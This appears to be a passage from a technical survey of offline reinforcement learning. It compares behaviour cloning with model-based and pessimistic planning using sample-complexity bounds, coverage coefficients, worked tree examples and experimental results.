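A small version has two actions, left and right, and a horizon of 3. Two choices lead the learner to a leaf along one of four final edges, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Each leaf has two versions, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The learner knows these rewards, but not how likely each edge is to lead to the version with reward 1. There are three equally likely contexts, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. In every context, edge 4 gives reward 1 with probability 0.55. One of the other three edges, which depends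 on the context, gives reward 1 with probability 0.633, and the remaining two do so with probability 0.5. The expert always turns right, so it takes edge 4.

The model class has two members, which disagree about where the best edge is:

| Context | Best edge in model A | Best edge in model B | Expert's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Under both models, every recorded trajectory goes right twice and has a 55% chance of earning a reward. Any batch is therefore equally probable under A and B, so the learner can only guess between them.

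| Learner | Expected reward | Loss against the optimum | Loss against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloner | 0.55 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Planner with the true model | 0.633 | 0 | −0.083 |
| Planner with the wrong model | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.05 |

The cloner's loss of 0.083 is within the target of 0.1. Even a cloner that keeps a separate record for each context needs few trajectories to meet the target, since 11 trajectories include all three contexts with probability above 95%. The planner misses the target whenever it guesses wrong. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is a true model for which it guesses wrong at least half the time, and more trajectories would not change this.

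In the general construction, the tree has $|A|^{H-1}$ final edges and one context for each edge except the expert's. The expert's edge gives a reward with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$ and the best edge with probability $1/2+4\epsilon/3$. The expert therefore falls short of the best edge by $5\epsilon/6$, and a planner with the wrong model falls short by $4\epsilon/3$, so only the expert is within the target of $\epsilon$.

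The contexts are not essential, since the traveller's fork had the same defect without them. But the two models must differ in every context. If model B only swapped edges 1 and 2 and matched model A in context 3, a wrong guess would lose 0.133 in two of the three contexts, or 0.089 on average, which is within the target.

The result also depends on the expert never deviating. Suppose the expert took a random path in 5% of episodes. In any context, the models disagree about two of the four edges, so 2.5% of the trajectories would help to tell them apart. About 330 of these informative trajectories are enough to identify the true model with 95% confidence, which would take about 13,000 trajectories in total. That is far more than 11, but without the deviations no number of trajectories would be enough.

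### Better data for the planner

Nair and Doshi-Velez then relax the conditions by giving the planner $H$ separate transitions for each context instead of a trajectory. Each transition starts from a state and action drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every pair a positive probability. In medicine, this would mean putting a patient into any state of health and trying any treatment.

The quality of such data depends on the concentrability coefficient $C$, the smallest number for which

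$$\frac{\nu(s,a\,|\,\theta)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\le\;C$$

holds for every state, action and context, and for every distribution $\nu$ that some policy produces at some step. At the traveller's fork, a policy that always turns right reaches the right-hand road with probability 1. If that road makes up 1% of the data, $C$ is at least 100. If it never appears, $C$ is infinite.

Their upper bound for model-based learning is

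$$N = O\!\left(\frac{C\,H^6\,\log(H|M|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The sample bound comes from fitted Q-iteration, which replaces planning with a series of regressions. It starts with a value of zero when no steps are left. For each additional step, it fits a function of state, action and context to the recorded reward plus the highest value that the previous fit gives for the recorded next state. The squared error of each regression, averaged over the data, is of order $H^2\log(H|M|/\delta)/N$. The learned policy may visit states in different proportions from the data, which can multiply this squared error by up to $C$. Errors add up over as many as $H$ regressions and can reduce the policy's reward at each of $H$ steps, so the total loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{C H^2\log(H|M|/\delta)/N}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the factor of $H^6$.

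To apply this to models, Nair and Doshi-Velez turn each candidate model into its optimal value function. But for fitted Q-iteration, the class must contain the true value function and also be complete. Completeness means that applying the one-step update under the true transition model to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. A set of optimal value functions need not have this property.

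Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with a different algorithm that uses a second class of functions. They build the second class by updating each model's optimal value function under each of the other models. It has at most $|M|^2$ members, which only doubles the logarithm, and it always contains the updates the algorithm needs. Their bound is

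$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|M|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

single transitions, where $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the largest possible reward. With $\epsilon$ in units of reward, the power of the horizon is again six. The corollary from Nair and Doshi-Velez therefore holds with this algorithm, but does not follow from plain fitted Q-iteration.

This gives models an advantage over value functions. Chen and Jiang conjectured that a small $C$ and a class containing the optimal value function are not enough for a learner that uses only value functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) proves that the amount of data such a learner needs can grow with the number of states. Model-based learning and cloning both need only realizability from their classes, so they differ in the coverage they require.

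### How large C can get

Chen and Jiang proved that in some environments $C$ is large for every choice of $\mu$. Their example is a tree in which one leaf gives a reward with probability $1/2+\epsilon$ and all the others with probability $1/2$. A learner has to test the leaves more or less one by one, which takes about $|A|^H/\epsilon^2$ samples even if it chooses each sample after seeing the earlier ones. With two actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 million samples, while $\log|M|$ is only about 14. Each leaf can be reached with certainty by some policy, and any $\mu$ gives at least one of the million leaves no more than a millionth of the data, so $C$ is at least a million.

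$C$ can be much smaller in other environments. Chen and Jiang describe a grid that the learner sees only through camera images. There may be an unlimited number of different images, but a suitable data distribution has $C$ equal to the number of grid cells times the number of actions, or 100 for 25 cells and 4 actions.

A problem can be easy even when $C$ is large. In an example from *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), the learner chooses once between a good option that is common in the data and a bad one that is rare. Finding a good policy should be easy, but $C$ is large because it also depends on policies that choose the bad option.

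Nair and Doshi-Velez prove similar lower bounds for problems with contexts. The tree gives a bound of $|A|^H/(H\epsilon^2)$. A second problem has one meaningful choice, among $|A|$ actions, and one candidate model for each possible best action. Its bound is $|M|/\epsilon^2$, whereas ordinary supervised learning would need only about $\log|M|$ examples, because each trial here tests just one action. Another construction has $K$ contexts, $K$ actions and $K$ models, and in model $k$ the best action for context $i$ is action $i+k$ (mod $K$). The best action in every context differs between any two models, so each trial again gives evidence about only one model, and the learner needs at least a constant times $K/(H\epsilon^2)$ contexts.

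Their last lower bound, for a learner that cannot choose its data, is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{C\,|A|^{H}}{H\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The paper gives no proof of this lower bound, and the bound cannot be right for large trees. Every final edge is reachable, so $C$ is at least $|A|^{H-1}$, and a formula with both $C$ and $|A|^H$ counts the size of the tree twice. The bound also contradicts the paper's upper bound, in which $\log|M|$ grows only in proportion to $H$. With two actions and a horizon of 100, the lower bound would be more than $10^{14}$ times the upper bound, ignoring constants.

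A simpler argument still supports their conclusion that the data requirement grows linearly with $C$. Suppose the best edge is one of two that each receive a share $1/C$ of the data. The learner needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of these edges, or about $C/\epsilon^2$ transitions. For the expert who took a random path in 5% of episodes, each rare edge received 1.25% of the data, so $C$ was 80 and $C/\epsilon^2$ was 8,000, which is roughly consistent with the 13,000 trajectories calculated above.

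Real batches come from running some policy, which makes coverage harder. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data a learner needs if someone must fix the data-collecting policy in advance, without knowing the environment. The answer is at least a constant times

$$\frac{|A|^{\min(|S|-1,\,H)}\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

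episodes, even with the best choice of policy, which is to pick every action with equal probability. The proof builds on a combination lock, a row of states where only one action in each leads forward. With 21 states, two actions and at least 20 steps, random actions reach the end about once in a million episodes. If the experimenter could instead start from any state and try any action, the number of transitions needed would grow only polynomially with the states, actions and horizon.

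This lower bound applies to every learner, whether or not it uses a model. Xiao and colleagues also analysed a simple method that estimates transition probabilities by counting and then plans with them, using data collected by uniformly random actions. The amount of data this method needs matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors, so no other method could do much better in the worst case.

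They also showed that finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one takes exponentially many episodes even when the data-collecting policy is already within $2\epsilon$. A cloner could get close to the data-collecting policy with far fewer episodes. The exponential requirement comes from trying to improve on that policy.

### Errors in a model compound too

Even with good coverage, a planner has its own version of compounding errors. The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's value in a slightly wrong model can be from its true value. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference between the true and the modelled probabilities of the next state, so that the model puts at most a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the reward at one step. For rewards between 0 and 1, the finite-horizon version that appears in Lobel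 and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, is

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4},$$

where $\hat J$ is the value in the model. The second term adds up, over all the steps, the misplaced probability $\epsilon_T/2$ times the reward that is still to come.

This sum overestimates the error in long episodes, because it can misplace more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and the modelled distributions over states still overlap after each step. The overlap shrinks by a factor of at worst $1-\epsilon_T/2$ per step, which gives, for a known reward,

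$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;H-\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\Big)^{H}\right).$$

They show that the bound is exact in the discounted version. In the worst case, the true environment always stays in a state with reward 1, while the model has a small probability at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0.

If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the sharper bound allows an error of 10.5 for a horizon of 50 and 36.6 for a horizon of 100. A cloner with an error rate of 1% had worst-case losses of 10.9 and 37.2. The figures are close because the calculations are nearly the same, with a 1% chance per step of leaving the right path for good in both cases.

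A planner can lose up to twice the simulation error, because its model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses. Errors in the reward matter much less because they grow only linearly with the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.5 over 50 steps.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, treat the environment as a second expert, whose "state" is a state-action pair and whose "action" is the next state. Fitting one-step predictions is then cloning the environment. Their bound on the error in evaluating a policy has one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. Both terms grow quadratically with the effective horizon. A planner that improves on the expert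 cannot avoid the second term, because its policy must differ from the expert's.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that progress has to come from a different training objective instead of a sharper analysis. Xu and colleagues proposed one such objective, which trains the model against a classifier trained to distinguish simulated transitions from recorded ones. This makes the model term linear in the horizon, but the term for the difference between policies remains quadratic. With 20 trajectories from each of three simulated locomotion tasks, models trained this way evaluated the data-collecting policy more accurately than models trained on one-step predictions. The experiment did not test policies that differ from the data-collecting one, which are the main difficulty for a planner.

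### Weighing the comparison

Nair and Doshi-Velez conclude that their results provide "formal justification for imitation learning over model-based learning" in this setting and agree with earlier experiments. Part of this conclusion rests on comparing two upper bounds. When the bounds are expanded, the term with the highest power of the horizon $H$ is $H^6 d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ for cloning and $CH^6\log(H|M|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ for planning. Both terms contain $H^6$, and $d$ and $\log|M|$ both measure the size of a class, so the main difference is the factor $C$.

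An upper bound only shows that a certain amount of data is enough, and both of these are loose. Xiao and colleagues cite a sharper result for estimating a model by counting and then planning, in problems where the transition probabilities may change at every step. By this result, the method needs about $H^3/(d_m\epsilon^2)$ trajectories, where $d_m$ is the smallest probability with which the data-collecting policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. In the running example, $d_m$ can be at most 1/400, because there are 400 pairs, so the bound is at least 2 million trajectories. Cloning an expert whose policy may also change at every step takes about 50,000 by the corresponding bound. By these bounds, planning still needs 40 times as many trajectories as cloning, even with perfectly even coverage, but it gives a policy close to the best one rather than one close to the expert.

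The difference in comparators also affects the tree. The cloning theorem allows a loss of $\epsilon+\alpha$, which is 0.183 in the example, while the impossibility theorem requires the planner to stay within $\epsilon=0.1$. A planner with the wrong model would meet the cloning theorem's standard. The impossibility still holds under a common standard that is strict enough, because a cloner can come arbitrarily close to the expert and a planner with the wrong model always stays 0.05 below the expert. But if the standard were a loss of at most 0.05 against the optimum, the cloner would never meet it, and a planner that guessed at random would meet it half the time.

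The two sets of bounds also apply to different batches. The cloning bound doesn't apply to data from $\mu$, which has no expert to copy, and the planning bound is usually vacuous for expert trajectories because $C$ is infinite. Of these results, only the impossibility theorem compares the two methods on the same data.

Cloning avoids the dependence on $C$ partly because its policy class contains the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitators that instead choose a value function and derive their policy from it. A lower bound limits what these imitators can learn from demonstrations alone, but it no longer applies if the expert explores enough. The paper measures the expert's exploration with a coverage coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over states and the policies the algorithm might return, of how often the policy visits the state to how often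 the expert does. The amount of expert data in the paper's guarantee grows with the square of this coefficient if the class of value functions is convex, and with its fourth power otherwise.

The impossibility theorem also assumes that the learner must choose one model and plan optimally in it. Without this restriction the theorem would be false, because a learner with a model class can always ignore it and clone the expert. In the tree, the learner can even beat the expert by using both models. In each episode it flips a coin to choose between the edge that is optimal in model A and the one that is optimal in model B. Whichever model is true, it earns 0.633 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.567. This is better than the expert's 0.55, and the loss of 0.067 against the optimum is within the target.

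The trick works only because there are so few candidate models. With three models whose best plans take different edges, the average falls to 0.544, below the expert, and with many models it approaches 0.5. But always turning right earns 0.55 under every candidate, so with three or more such models, a planner that maximized its worst-case reward would turn right and match the cloner.

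## How cautious planning changes the comparison

The planner in the tree failed because it treated its chosen model as correct everywhere, even on edges that appeared in no trajectory. A more careful approach, called pessimism, assigns low value to actions that the batch does not support. It greatly reduces the coverage that planning needs, and on expert data it makes a planner behave much like a cloner.

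### Subtracting a penalty

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains pessimism with a single choice between two options. Option 1 pays 1 on average and option 2 pays 0, and both payments vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The batch contains one trial of option 2, and the rest are of option 1. In a large batch, the average for option 1 is very close to 1. But the single trial of option 2 pays more than 1 about 16% of the time, and a learner that picks the option with the higher average then chooses the wrong one.

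A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. If option $a$ has $n_a$ trials, the penalty is

$$b_a=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4|A|/\delta)}{n_a}}.$$

With 100 trials in total and $\delta=0.05$, this is 3.19 for option 2 and 0.32 for option 1. The planner now chooses option 2 only if its one trial gives a reward above about 3.9, which happens in fewer than one batch in 10,000.

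The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every option's true mean $r_a$ lies within $b_a$ of its recorded average $\bar r_a$. Let $a^*$ be the best option and $\hat a$ the one the learner picks. Then

$$r_{a^*}\;\le\;(\bar r_{a^*}-b_{a^*})+2b_{a^*}\;\le\;(\bar r_{\hat a}-b_{\hat a})+2b_{a^*}\;\le\;r_{\hat a}+2b_{a^*}.$$

The middle step holds because the learner picked the option with the highest penalised average. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best option, however few trials the other options have. The argument also works with any option in place of $a^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as every option that the batch covers well.

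Planning over many steps uses the same idea. The planner counts how often each state-action pair occurs, written $n(s,a)$, and estimates the transition model $\hat P$ by counting, as before. It then plans backwards from the last step, but subtracts a penalty each time:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')-b_h(s,a),\;0\Big\}.$$

In the simplest version the penalty is about $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, ignoring logarithms. With a horizon of 50, that is 5 for a state-action pair with 100 records and 0.5 for a pair with 10,000. A pair with no records gets the largest possible penalty, so its value is zero. The penalties carry backwards through the plan, so an action also loses value if it leads to poorly recorded states. The planned policy's loss relative to any comparison policy is at most about twice the total penalty that the comparison policy would collect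 along its own path.

The method is called VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a version that starts from the most frequently recorded action in each state and changes it only when the penalised plan has a higher value. If the batch is so small that the penalties cancel every estimate, this planner copies the most common action in each state.

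### What the batch has to cover

The measure of coverage that suits a pessimistic planner is the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the comparator policy spends on a pair and $\mu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so $C^*$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the data come from the comparator itself. If 80% of the data come from the comparator, $C^*$ is at most 1.25.

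The coefficient $C$ bounds the same ratio for every possible policy, so a small $C$ is a much stronger requirement. In Chen and Jiang's tree with about a million leaves, $C$ is at least a million for any batch, but $C^*$ is 2 if half of the batch's trajectories lead to the best leaf. The planner doesn't need $C^*$ as an input to benefit from a low value.

$C^*$ depends on the comparator. When the expert in the four-edge tree follows a random path in 5% of episodes, about 96% of the trajectories use the expert's usual edge, so $C^*$ for always turning right is about 1.04. Only 1.25% of the trajectories use the best edge, so $C^*$ for the best path is 80. A cautious planner would need few trajectories to match the expert and many more to find the better edge. If the expert never deviates, $C^*$ for the best path is infinite, and a cautious planner cannot find that path from the data.

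### The tree with a cautious planner

A planner can also be pessimistic without penalties by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return across all the models that fit the data. Chen and colleagues describe a line of research that takes this approach. The following figures apply this approach to the tree with $\epsilon=0.1$. They are calculated from the reward probabilities in Nair and Doshi-Velez's proof and are not a result from their paper. Both candidate models fit the expert's trajectories equally well, so the planner keeps both.

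| Choice in a given context | Reward if model A is true | Reward if model B is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best edge in model A | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best edge in model B | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| Expert's edge | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Even coin flip between the two suspected edges | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |

A planner that must pick one edge in each context takes the expert's edge. It loses 0.083 against the optimum, as the cloner does, and meets the target of 0.1 whichever model is true. A planner with penalties also takes the expert's edge, because the other edges have no records. If the planner may randomise, its best choice is the coin flip described earlier, which loses 0.067.

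The result for a single edge assumes that the planner optimises the worst case in each context separately. If it instead optimises the worst-case average over the three contexts, it can hedge without randomising by taking model A's edge in one context, model B's edge in another and the expert's edge in the third. This policy earns 0.561 under either model, slightly more than the expert.

The impossibility theorem therefore covers only planners that commit to one model. With the same expert trajectories and the same two models, a cautious planner meets the target every time. Model-based learning can still work with expert data, even though a learner cannot tell from those data which untried edge is best.

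### When copying the most common choice is better

Rashidinejad and colleagues use $C^*$ as a scale that runs from pure expert data, at 1, to data with a broad mix of actions. They study how fast the loss relative to the best policy falls across this scale, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, not trajectories. They begin with a single repeated choice, where the cautious rule's loss is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

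If $C^*$ is below 2, the best option makes up more than half of the records, which is the case where copying the most common option works well. The loss from copying is then at most

$$\exp\!\big(-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12\,\|\,\tfrac1{C^*})\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here a measure of how different a fair coin is from one that lands heads with probability $1/C^*$. With $C^*=1.25$ the divergence is 0.223. After 50 records, the loss from copying is at most about 0.00001, while $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ is 0.16. The second figure leaves out constants and logarithms, and the cautious rule will often do better than its guarantee, but that guarantee improves only as $1/\sqrt N$.

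Adjusting the penalty doesn't solve this. With an extremely large penalty, the cautious rule copies the most common option, and with no penalty it uses the raw averages. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty works best for every $C^*$. A penalty heavy enough to give an exponential rate when $C^*$ is 1.5 is too heavy when $C^*$ is 6, where the loss should fall as $1/\sqrt N$. For $C^*\ge 2$, the cautious rule with a moderate penalty is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

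The advantage of copying disappears when there is more than one state. Suppose a clinic sees two types of patient, and 24% of future patients are of the rarer type. In the records, 60.8% of entries show the common type getting the right drug, 19.2% show the rare type getting the right drug and 20% show the rare type getting the wrong one. Here $C^*$ is still 1.25, but the most common choice for the rare type is the wrong drug. A learner that copies this choice fails 24% of patients, no matter how many records it has. The cautious rule compares the outcomes of the two drugs and chooses the right one once there are enough records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in such problems, copying the most common action can lose $C^*-1$ however many records the learner has.

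For problems with several states but a single step, the cautious rule has a loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{|S|}{N},$$

and no learner can improve on this apart from logarithms. Near $C^*=1$ only the second term matters, and it comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. This is the same rate as cloning. As $C^*$ grows, the first term takes over and the rate changes smoothly from $1/N$ to $1/\sqrt N$.

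### Planning over many steps

The multi-step results are less complete. In the table, $H$ is the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batch | Loss of VI-LCB is at most | Any learner can lose at least |
|---|---|---|
| $C^*$ within about $1/N$ of 1 | $\lvert S\rvert H^4/N$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ |
| Larger $C^*$ | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert C^*H^5/N}$ | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert (C^*-1)H^3/N}+\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ |

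With a horizon of 50, the extra factor of $H^2$ alone means the guarantee requires 2,500 times as much data as the lower bound in both cases.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor for larger $C^*$ by changing the penalty. The original penalty allows for the largest possible reward still to come. The new one depends on how much the value of the next state varies under the estimated model, so an action gets a small penalty if all its likely outcomes are worth about the same. For a finite horizon, with transition probabilities that may change at every step, the planner needs about

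$$\frac{H^4|S|C^*}{\epsilon^2}$$

single transitions, and they prove a lower bound that matches this apart from logarithms. The simpler penalty needs $H^6$ in place of $H^4$. An earlier method also reached $H^4$, but only after the batch exceeded about $H^9|S|C^*$ transitions, which for 100 states and a horizon of 50 is about $2\times10^{17}$. The result from Li and colleagues holds for every target loss.

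In the running example, with a target loss of 5 and $C^*=1$, the formula gives 25 million transitions, or 500,000 trajectories. By the corresponding bound, cloning a deterministic expert takes about 50,000 trajectories. The lower bound cannot apply to pure expert data, since cloning needs fewer trajectories there. Still, the example shows that a guarantee designed for all batches can require much more data than necessary when the batch comes from an expert.

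Li and colleagues also refine the coefficient by capping $d^*(s,a)$ at $1/|S|$. If the data cover all 400 state-action pairs evenly, $C^*$ can be as high as 400, because the best policy might spend all its time in one state. The capped coefficient is at most 4. With a coefficient of 4, the bound is 2 million trajectories, the same as the earlier bound for planning with perfectly even coverage.

Estimating a model has a theoretical advantage over learning values directly in this setting. According to Chen and colleagues, planners that estimate a model reach the optimal rate even with very little data, and it is an open question whether model-free methods can do the same while still using less memory.

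The upper bound also contains $C^*$ where the lower bound contains $C^*-1$, which makes a large difference for batches that are nearly but not quite expert. With 100 states, 100,000 transitions and $C^*=1.01$, the upper rate is 0.032 and the lower rate is 0.004, ignoring the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal here too and that their proof is not sharp enough to show it.

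In a problem with one step, the cautious rule picks the best action whenever that action is much more common in the data than the alternatives. Problems with many steps are harder because errors in the estimated value of the next state can change that choice. One analysis closes the gap for a small example with three steps, two states per step and two actions. It treats actions with nearly equal values separately from actions whose values differ by more than about $\sqrt{(C^*-1)/N}$. The bound from Li and colleagues still contains $C^*$, so it doesn't settle the conjecture, and the historical notes on batch learning in Chen and colleagues mention neither a proof nor a counterexample.

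### Penalties without counting

Counting visits doesn't work when states are camera images or joint angles, because almost no state occurs twice. Two methods from 2020 instead use the learned model's uncertainty to estimate how well the batch supports an action. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and in its simulations any unknown pair leads to a low-reward state that the agent can't leave.

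The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL are weaker than those for VI-LCB. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that MOPO's analysis does not specify how the loss depends on coverage, and that MOReL's coverage assumption does not extend to pure expert data. MOPO's analysis also requires the penalty to cover the model's error for every possible value function. VI-LCB needs this only for the value estimates it computes, which makes the penalty smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$.

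In experiments from the time, model-based methods tended to do better on randomly collected data, while methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour did better on nearly expert data. This roughly matches the theory, because a model adds little when the batch contains only one way of acting.

### A few expert trajectories and a larger, worse batch

The data can come from both experts and non-experts. A hospital, for example, might have a few records from its best specialist and thousands from everyone else. *Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data*, or MILO, fits a transition model to the larger batch and looks for a policy whose simulated behaviour resembles the expert's, with a penalty where the model is uncertain. It doesn't need recorded rewards, since the expert's trajectories define the goal.

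*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) proves that the large batch can come from a much worse policy than the expert's, as long as it covers the states and actions along the expert's path. In simulated locomotion tasks, the paper's algorithm, MILO, imitated the expert using very few expert state-action pairs and a larger batch from policies that scored less than half as much as the expert. Cloning failed completely in the same tests.

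Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, analyse a related method and show what happens without caution. With $M$ expert state-action pairs, an effective horizon $H$ and an average model error $\epsilon_T$ on the larger batch, the loss against the expert is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|F|/\delta)}{M}}+2H^2C\,\epsilon_T,$$

where $F$ is a set of functions that the method uses to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The number of expert examples now affects the loss only through a term linear in the horizon. The quadratic term depends on the larger batch, which is usually cheaper to extend. But $C$ here is the coefficient over all policies, because the simulated learner may wander anywhere. With a horizon of 50, a value of only 0.001 for $C\epsilon_T$ already allows a loss of 5. In their practical version, Park and Yang therefore also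 penalise uncertainty in the model.

They present the linear term as an improvement over cloning's quadratic loss, but Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning's loss can also be linear in the horizon when the policy shares its parameters across steps. The expert term also falls only as $1/\sqrt M$, while the loss from cloning a deterministic expert falls as $1/N$. The case for the extra batch is strongest when expert data are so scarce that a cloned policy often reaches states that the expert data don't cover.

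### When rewards help even with expert data

Kumar and colleagues ask whether methods that use rewards can do better than cloning even when the demonstrations are expert or nearly so. Their theory compares two learners that count. The cloner copies the recorded frequencies of actions, and the planner is a version of VI-LCB with a penalty based on variance. The total reward in an episode is at most 1. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the loss against the best policy is at most

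$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\quad\text{for cloning and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}\quad\text{for planning,}$$

with $N$ again counting transitions. For 100 states and an effective horizon of 50, this gives the following bounds:

| $C^*$ | Cloning, 100,000 transitions | Planning, 100,000 transitions | Cloning, 10 million transitions | Planning, 10 million transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
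| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| 1.1 | no guarantee | 0.29 | no guarantee | 0.024 |

Cloning has the better bound for pure expert data, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on its rate there without further assumptions. But a small departure from $C^*=1$ adds a term to cloning's bound that more data do not reduce, because cloning copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the good actions. This bound is a worst case. A cloner that always took the most common action would avoid many rare mistakes, though the clinic example shows that this can also fail.

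Even a good expert can produce a batch with $C^*$ above 1, because people make occasional mistakes and some experts randomise. The starting states may also differ between the demonstrations and later use, as can happen with robots and self-driving cars.

Having few critical states also favours learning from rewards. A state is not critical if many actions there lose at most a small amount $\epsilon/H$ compared with the best one. On a cliff path every state is critical, but a robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways and needs care only when closing its gripper.

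Kumar and colleagues show that a method restricted to actions found in the data can do at least as well as cloning, up to a constant, if an episode contains about one critical state on average. In the other states, the method can quickly learn from rewards which actions are good enough, while a cloner keeps trying to reproduce the expert's exact choices. The proof assumes that every state-action pair appears in the batch at least a minimum number of times. A deterministic expert never produces such a batch, so the result applies to experts who vary their actions.

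### Why noisy demonstrations can be better

Perfect demonstrations do not show what happens after a mistake. A batch from an expert who sometimes makes mistakes contains both failures and recoveries, and the learner can use the rewards to tell them apart. The noise injection described earlier serves a similar purpose for cloning, but it records the action the expert intended, whereas this batch records the bad actions themselves, so the learner has to use rewards to avoid them.

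The formal condition is that there is a share $b$ such that every pair the best policy visits with a frequency of at least $b/H$ makes up at least a share $b$ of the data. The loss is then at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt b+\frac{C^*|S|}{N}.$$

Kumar and colleagues set $b$ to about $\sqrt H/N$ and conclude that the loss grows as $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for cloning expert data. A bound of order $\sqrt H$ is uninformative because the total reward is at most 1. Setting $b$ to the larger share $\sqrt{H/N}$ gives a useful bound, whose main terms add up to $2(H/N)^{1/4}$.

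With 100 states, a horizon of 50 and 100,000 transitions, this bound is about 0.32, much worse than the 0.05 for cloning pure expert data. With 10,000 states and $C^*=2$, it is about 0.52, while cloning's bound is 5, which is useless. Noisy data have the better guarantee when the batch is small compared with the number of states. Even then, the condition is hard to meet, because at most 44 pairs can each make up the required 2.2% of the data.

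The experiments support noisy data more strongly than this bound does. On small grid mazes with a reward only at the goal, cloning did best with pure expert data. When the starting states differed from those in the demonstrations, the methods that use rewards did much better than cloning and gained more from adding random trajectories to the batch.

For larger problems, Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately underestimates the value of actions that are rare in the data. Unlike the planner in their theory, CQL doesn't estimate a transition model, so these experiments measure the benefit of rewards and noisy data, not of a learned model. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot tasks. All batches were the same size, and the noisy ones included failed attempts by a scripted expert.

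| Task | Cloning on expert data | Tuned CQL on expert data | CQL on noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The tuning made a large difference. Without it, CQL on expert data was about as good as cloning or worse. The tuning used no new trials in the environment, whereas Kumar and colleagues favoured cloning by reporting the best version of each cloned policy found during training. On expert data in other domains the results were closer. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL succeeded 55.9% of the time and cloning 53.2%, and in a large maze cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. With human demonstrations of hand movements, CQL did better than cloning at hammering and worse at opening a door.

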